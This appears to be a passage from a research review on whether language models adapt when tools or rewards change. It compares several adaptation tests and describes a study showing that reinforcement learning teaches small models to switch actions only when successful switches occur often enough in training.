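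If a player changes options exactly once in 100 trials, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is wrong only once. But when the same model makes its own choices, it never changes options. Centaur's success at prediction is therefore weak evidence that it can adapt.

The tests also differ in how much one failure proves and in what happens to an agent that doesn't adapt:

| Test | Does one failure prove that something has changed? | Whose choices are in the history? | If the agent doesn't adapt |
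|---|---|---|---|
| Tool groups | yes | its own | it can often still draft the email |
| Renamed tools | yes | its own | it can't finish the task |
| Four words | yes | a player who is always right | its predictions are wrong |
| Single reversal | no | its own | it earns 0.2 per trial instead of 0.8 |

These differences could explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Sonnet 5 had to find the right tool to continue, while DeepSeek could finish its turn without one. Centaur had to tell a switch from bad luck, which the models in the four-word test did not have to do. No study varies all these features with the same model, so we can't say how much each contributes. But adding one instruction changed GPT-5.5's score by 0.72, three times the largest difference between models under the usual instructions, so a ranking based on one prompt is weak evidence about which model adapts best.

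### Does reinforcement learning make models stubborn?

Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning, which could make the models more or less likely to switch actions. The familiar action usually earns the reward, so a model could learn to persist with it even after it stops working. But switching at the right time also earns rewards, which could have the opposite effect.

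Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with a puzzle about a locked chest. The key normally opens it with probability 0.8 per try. In a small share of games, v, the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ).

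With v = 0.05, π rises to 0.21 after one failure and 0.57 after two. If only one try remains, the key succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. The hammer is better once π exceeds 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44, so the best policy is to switch to the hammer after two failures.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games. The player in those games chose the hammer with a probability equal to its belief that the lock had changed. The models learned to hedge in the same way, by choosing at random between the tools, which is different from calling several tools on the same turn. Reinforcement learning then made them more decisive:

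| Failures with the key | Belief that the lock has changed | Chance of choosing the hammer before reinforcement learning | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

The models became less willing to switch when the evidence was weak and more willing when it was strong, but only if they already tried the hammer often enough. When the training games included a switch in at most 1 of every 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 reinforcement-learning runs learned this behavior, and the models became even less likely to use the hammer.

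The reason is that the training algorithm makes a group of attempts at the same puzzle and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. Runs had about even odds of learning to switch when the researchers expected 35 groups to contain a successful switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before.

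These models were tiny by current standards, with at most 85 million parameters, and the lock never changed during a game. But Singh and colleagues' results on a larger model fit the same explanation. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent on unchanged tasks, but only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent on changed ones. When half of the training tasks contained a change, success on new changed tasks reached 27.6 per cent, with almost no loss on unchanged ones.
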